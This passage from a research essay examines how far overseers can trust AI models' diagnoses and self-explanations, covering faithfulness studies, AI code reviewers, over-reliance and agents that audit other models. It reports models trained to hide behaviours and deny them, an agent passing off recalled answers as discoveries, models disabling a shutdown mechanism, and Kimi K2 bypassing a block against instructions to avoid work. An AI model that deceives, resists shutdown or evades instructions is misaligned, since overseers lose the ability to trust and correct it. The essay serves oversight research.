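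The tool did help in individual cases, including one that looks like retrieval. A user showed Gemma code that a decompiler had recovered from a finished program. Gemma explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to stop the compiler from optimizing, but the decompiler had produced it. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorized association. Opus had estimated a 25% chance that Gemma would make the same mistake when shown only the expression. After seeing the descriptions, Opus raised its estimate to 72%, and Gemma did make the mistake.

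The experiment excluded methods that change a model's activity, because using them would come close to running the test instead of predicting its result. Its negative finding therefore doesn't apply to the interventions in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California.

### Can a model learn to predict its own behaviour?

Training might make models' explanations more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question.

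In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and added that the answer was probably no. Before the training, the model noted this opinion in its written reasoning but gave a moral argument for agreeing with it. Afterwards, it wrote there that the act was inconsiderate, then said it would change its answer to match the user's view. The training made the model more open about deferring to the user but did not make it defer less.

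When questions contained planted cues, the training added 35 points to a score that combines detecting the cue's influence with avoiding false alarms. On one dataset, the other model could detect 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%. On general questions without planted cues, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. These figures use different measures, so the contrast is not quite as extreme as it looks. But on two of the four general datasets, even the small gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than from better explanations.

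The training also didn't transfer between cues and general questions, and training on cues in favor of an option barely helped with cues against one. Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast between 35 and 2 points as a sign that success with hints can overstate how well a method works elsewhere.

They used CHIVE's more varied experiments as training data instead. After each of its own answers, a model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. This improved predictions about new cases, including conversations from a different source, and about planted hints that the training had not included. The table shows how often two Qwen models said that removing a hint would change their answer:

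| Model and hint | Hint had changed the answer (before → after training) | Hint had made no difference (before → after training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam-question cues | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam-question cues | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost every question, while the large model almost always answered no. Both were more accurate after training, but the large model still failed to identify most of the hints that had changed its answer.

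A programmer normally wants an explanation in words rather than a yes or no about an edit someone has already thought of. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations. The explanations helped weak models predict the claims, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong models.

#### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

A model might explain its own behaviour well because it has information that nobody else has, or because it has learned how similar models usually behave. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about the first one. The second model predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles.

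Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a decision and an explanation. If a model changed its heart-disease diagnosis when only the patient's age changed, for instance, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Other models then predicted its decisions on similar cases, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

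gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 70% to 79% is a gain of 9/30, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Replacing a model's explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision lowered the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

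The two studies used different tasks. Mayne and colleagues asked for yes-or-no decisions on short lists of facts, where an explanation can name the facts that mattered. CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour in long, untidy conversations, where the cause may be something the model would not mention. Debugging a large project seems closer to CHIVE's task.

Even on the simpler tasks, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and explained that it would avoid active intervention. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

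### Correct predictions without the cause

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests explanations on people as well as on models, because simulatability measures how useful an explanation is, and a useful explanation can still be false. Anyone who believed that Clever Hans could add would have predicted most of his answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carries the 1 also leads to correct predictions of its sums, even though it adds in another way.

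Whether researchers can detect a false explanation depends on which edits to the prompt they try. One prompt in CHIVE's data asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. On the original prompt, the model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The model chose the show in 30 of 30 answers when it was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. A reader who accepted the stated reason would have predicted the choice correctly as long as the show's position didn't change.

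A faithful explanation can also score badly if the model's behaviour is partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 77.8% of the possible gain.

Prediction is therefore a fair test of an explanation only when competing explanations predict different results. For example, to test a model's claim that it found the calendar bug by tracing the loop, researchers would have to move the fault, not just rename the variables.

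## How far should an overseer trust a model's diagnosis and explanation?

An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to act on a model's diagnosis. This could be a programmer reading a model's comments on new code, a paid rater using one model's criticism to judge another's answers, or a safety researcher who has asked an agent why another model misbehaved. Overseers usually judge a diagnosis by the model's past record and how well it explains itself, but both can mislead them when a case is new.

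### Why a good record can mislead

Suppose a team has tried a model on 100 past bugs. Sixty were familiar, meaning that the fix or a near copy was probably in the model's training data. These figures are invented:

| Bugs | Number | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| New | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

In the team's record, the model was right 70% of the time, but if the next bug is new, the team should expect only a 40% chance of a right answer. That 70% is a good forecast only if future bugs include the same share of familiar ones. If nine in ten were new, the model would be right 45% of the time.

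The record can also improve while the model gets no better at new bugs. If a later version had trained on 30 more of the fixes, 90 of the 100 bugs would be familiar. The model would then diagnose 81 of those and 4 of the other 10. Its record would rise to 85%, but its accuracy on new bugs would still be 40%.

The gap may be much smaller for a strong model. Doubao-Seed, for instance, repaired moderately hard bugs about as often when it probably hadn't trained on the fixes as when it probably had. A team can't tell whether this is true of its own model unless it records results for the two groups of bugs separately.

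Familiar bugs seldom reach overseers because engineers can apply the known fix, so many of the cases overseers see are new. People ask for a careful diagnosis when the usual fix has failed, when the code is a few days old or when a model has done something nobody has seen before. Mistakes often do the most harm in these cases. They are also hard to detect from the explanation, because a model can write an equally fluent one for a familiar bug and for a new bug that it has mistaken for a familiar one.

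The model's confidence is not a reliable warning of errors either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a fact-checking model whose confidence was fairly accurate. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks, including detecting deception, and gained only 0.4 points. Its model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

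### What model reviewers find and miss

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to help people check a model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, so they knew which bugs a good review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. People who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims.

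CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem in an answer, people who read the critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. Part of this difference may be due to the critiques persuading raters, and part arises because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged as suspicious.

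By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI code reviewer that could explore a whole project and execute code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The team deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The same underlying model also writes code, so its approval of that code is not an independent check. If the model retrieves the wrong fix for a familiar-looking bug, it may write that fix and then fail to notice the mistake in review.

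*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as code reviewers on 1,000 past changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, so it reached most of its diagnoses by reading.

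Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private projects that were not in the training data. Memory is only one possible cause of this drop, which resembles the gap between familiar and new bugs in the invented example. The private projects were also more than 30 times as large as the public ones, and a smaller share of their bugs was visible in the changed lines alone (22.8%, against 46.1%). Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference in visibility explains 20% of the drop.

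#### How many alarms are false?

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewers found, so an overseer can't learn from their result how often a warning is right. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short programs, some correct and some faulty. When the models had to explain and fix any fault they reported, they missed 0.8% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. When they gave only a verdict, they missed 1.0% and wrongly rejected 3.7%.

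These error rates look low, but how far to trust a warning also depends on how common bugs are. The table applies the rates for reviews with explanations to 100 programs:

| | 10 of 100 programs faulty | 1 of 100 programs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Correct programs rejected | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Chance that a rejection is right | 65% | 15% |

The programs came from well-known public benchmarks, so the models may have remembered the correct versions. On unfamiliar code, the models could miss more faults, raise more false alarms, or both.

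An apparent false alarm can also be correct. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the rejected programs and found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check. With the corrected labels, asking for explanations and fixes raised the false-alarm rate by 2.2 percentage points instead of 5.4.

A reviewer's explanation can also be more accurate than its verdict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An overseer who read only the verdicts would have missed the defect in all 16 cases.

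### When help turns into over-reliance

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the model caught 64.2% of the other half. The total depends on people who have read the model's review still finding everything they found without it.

Overseers might not look for problems the model didn't report. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that colleagues would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a review by ChatGPT. Those who had the review did not find more of the serious problems.

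People may also be reading less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects, someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

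Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a correct answer raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. When the answer was wrong, only 17.2% of people who saw an explanation gave the right answer, a smaller share than among those who saw none.

Jain and colleagues found a form of help that avoided this problem, at least at first. They showed some raters the web searches and quotations the model had collected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the model was right, these raters were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The equivalent in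 debugging would be to show a programmer the failing input and the relevant log lines before the model's conclusion.

After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the model's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the answers and explanations mostly led people to accept correct answers and did little to help them notice wrong ones.

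In the invented example, suppose a programmer working alone would diagnose 55% of new bugs correctly. Following the model would lower the programmer's accuracy on new bugs by 15 points, to 40%, even though the model's 70% record makes following it seem sensible.

### Agents that investigate other models

Researchers now also use models to diagnose other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes interpretability agents, which choose and run their own experiments to explain what happens inside a model or why it behaves as it does.

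In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 56 models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It could make ten guesses per run, so even a successful run may leave an overseer with nine wrong explanations and no sure way to pick out the right one. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

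#### An agent that already knew the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may have recalled its results. The researchers built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain parts of small language models that human researchers had already studied. In one task, the model being studied completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part it examined, and its explanations were often close to the published ones.

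The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the exact components and what each one does. During the investigation, it had not mentioned recognizing the task and had mostly used different terms from those in the published paper, so its reports looked like independent discoveries.

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones:

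result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any α. This one did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so it was using the evidence. At lower values its accuracy hardly changed, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. A sharper test would be to give the agent clean results from a different component. It would describe that component if it followed the evidence, or give the published answer if it relied on memory.

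The agent also disagreed with published findings in some cases. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. A check on 150 other texts supported the agent's evidence over the published description, since the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Tools that describe a model's internal activity in words can have the same problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about invented people, then had a second model describe what the first had learned. The second model got none of the facts right. When the researchers instead trained only the describing model on the facts, it attributed them to the other model, and its answers matched the facts up to 45% of the time under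 one method. Some of those matches may have been lucky, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But an accurate description would have contained none of these facts, and an overseer could not have told which model they came from. This may partly explain why such tools did not help predictors in the CHIVE experiments.

#### Why did the model misbehave?

The most familiar explanation of bad behaviour can be wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's alarming action turned out to have a harmless explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. An investigating model has presumably read a lot about AI systems that resist being switched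 off, so it could easily give self-preservation as the explanation without testing it.

### When the origin of a diagnosis doesn't matter

A practical engineer might object that it doesn't matter whether a model reasoned or remembered if someone can check the diagnosis. If a computer accepts a proof, the proof is correct even if the model remembered most of it. In a small example from Farrag, a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers never finished. Claude Haiku explained that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then calls itself with the same numbers forever. Its fix made the function return 7, the right answer, and pass the tests. Haiku may have memorized the correct version of this textbook function, but a developer who can run the code has no reason to care.

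The objection is right in this case and for many everyday bugs. In Farrag's study, 93.1% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests. For these bugs, an overseer can rely on the tests instead of the model.

However, this check is only as reliable as the tests. Farrag found that one benchmark's published code defined its tests but never ran them, so a wrong program could pass. On the programs with the most thorough tests, 85.1% of fixes passed.

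People also skip checks they could make. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged models' criticisms of research papers. One confirmed a criticism by checking the code, while another thought a criticism seemed correct but admitted not having read all of the code.

Checking takes time, and whether it is worth the time depends on how often the model is right. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a reviewer's comment roughly as follows:

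value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. At 70% accuracy, each comment saves 26 minutes on average. At the 40% that the hypothetical model achieves on new bugs, each saves two minutes. So the difference in accuracy between familiar and new bugs affects whether the model is worth consulting, even when a test can settle each diagnosis.

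#### What a test can't settle

Some diagnoses have no decisive check:

- **Nothing is wrong.** A test can reveal a bug but can't rule out every other bug. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.
- **A failure that nobody can repeat.** An agent may have used live services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving the full message history and copies of the files, but even these may not be enough to recreate the incident.
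- **The cause behind a successful repair.** Restarting a server may end a failure without showing what caused it, and a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway.
- **A model's motive.** Several motives can lead to the same action.

Researchers can still test a claim about a model's motive by working out what else would be true if the claim were right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a project. Older errors in the project blocked the change, and in 13% of runs the model got around the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have got around the block less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when researchers asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes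 have said that the errors didn't need fixing, but it never did.

The researchers also tested whether the model was trying to hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence of deliberate concealment. They acknowledged that the model may have recognized the test or found it confusing. *Model Incrimination* provides six settings for practising this kind of investigation.

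### A procedure for overseers

Suppose a photo website's server runs out of memory every night, and an agent blames the part of the program that stores recently viewed images. An overseer could proceed as follows:

1. **Check exposure.** Search for public reports of the same fault, compare their dates with the model's training cutoff, and look through the agent's log for lookups. Ask a fresh copy of the model what it knows about the fault without showing it the evidence. Mark the case as familiar, new or unknown before finding out whether the diagnosis is right.
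2. **Ask for a prediction that could fail.** The agent should name a result that its explanation predicts and a rival explanation doesn't. If image storage is at fault, memory use should rise as people view different photos, even when nobody uploads any. If the upload code is at fault, it should rise only with uploads.
3. **Run the edit.** Someone should test the prediction on a copy of the server by turning off uploads and then image storage, and repeat the test if the fault comes and goes. The agent's own account of what would happen is not a substitute.
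4. **Include cases with no fault.** Give the agent records from healthy servers, some with the same complaint attached, and count how often it still finds something to blame.
5. **Record accuracy separately for familiar and new cases.** Keep unknown cases apart from both, and use the figure for new cases when the next fault is new.

The last step is slow because it needs many new bugs. If a model diagnoses 16 out of 40 correctly, its true accuracy on new bugs could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Estimating it to within ten points either way would take about 90 new bugs, and the overseer would have to start again if the model changed.

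An overseer doesn't need all five steps for every diagnosis. If a fix is easy to test and undo, running the test is usually enough. Before an expensive or irreversible decision, the second and third steps are worth the delay even if the model has an excellent record. If nobody can run the edit, the overseer should treat the explanation as a suggestion about where to look next, however convincing it is.
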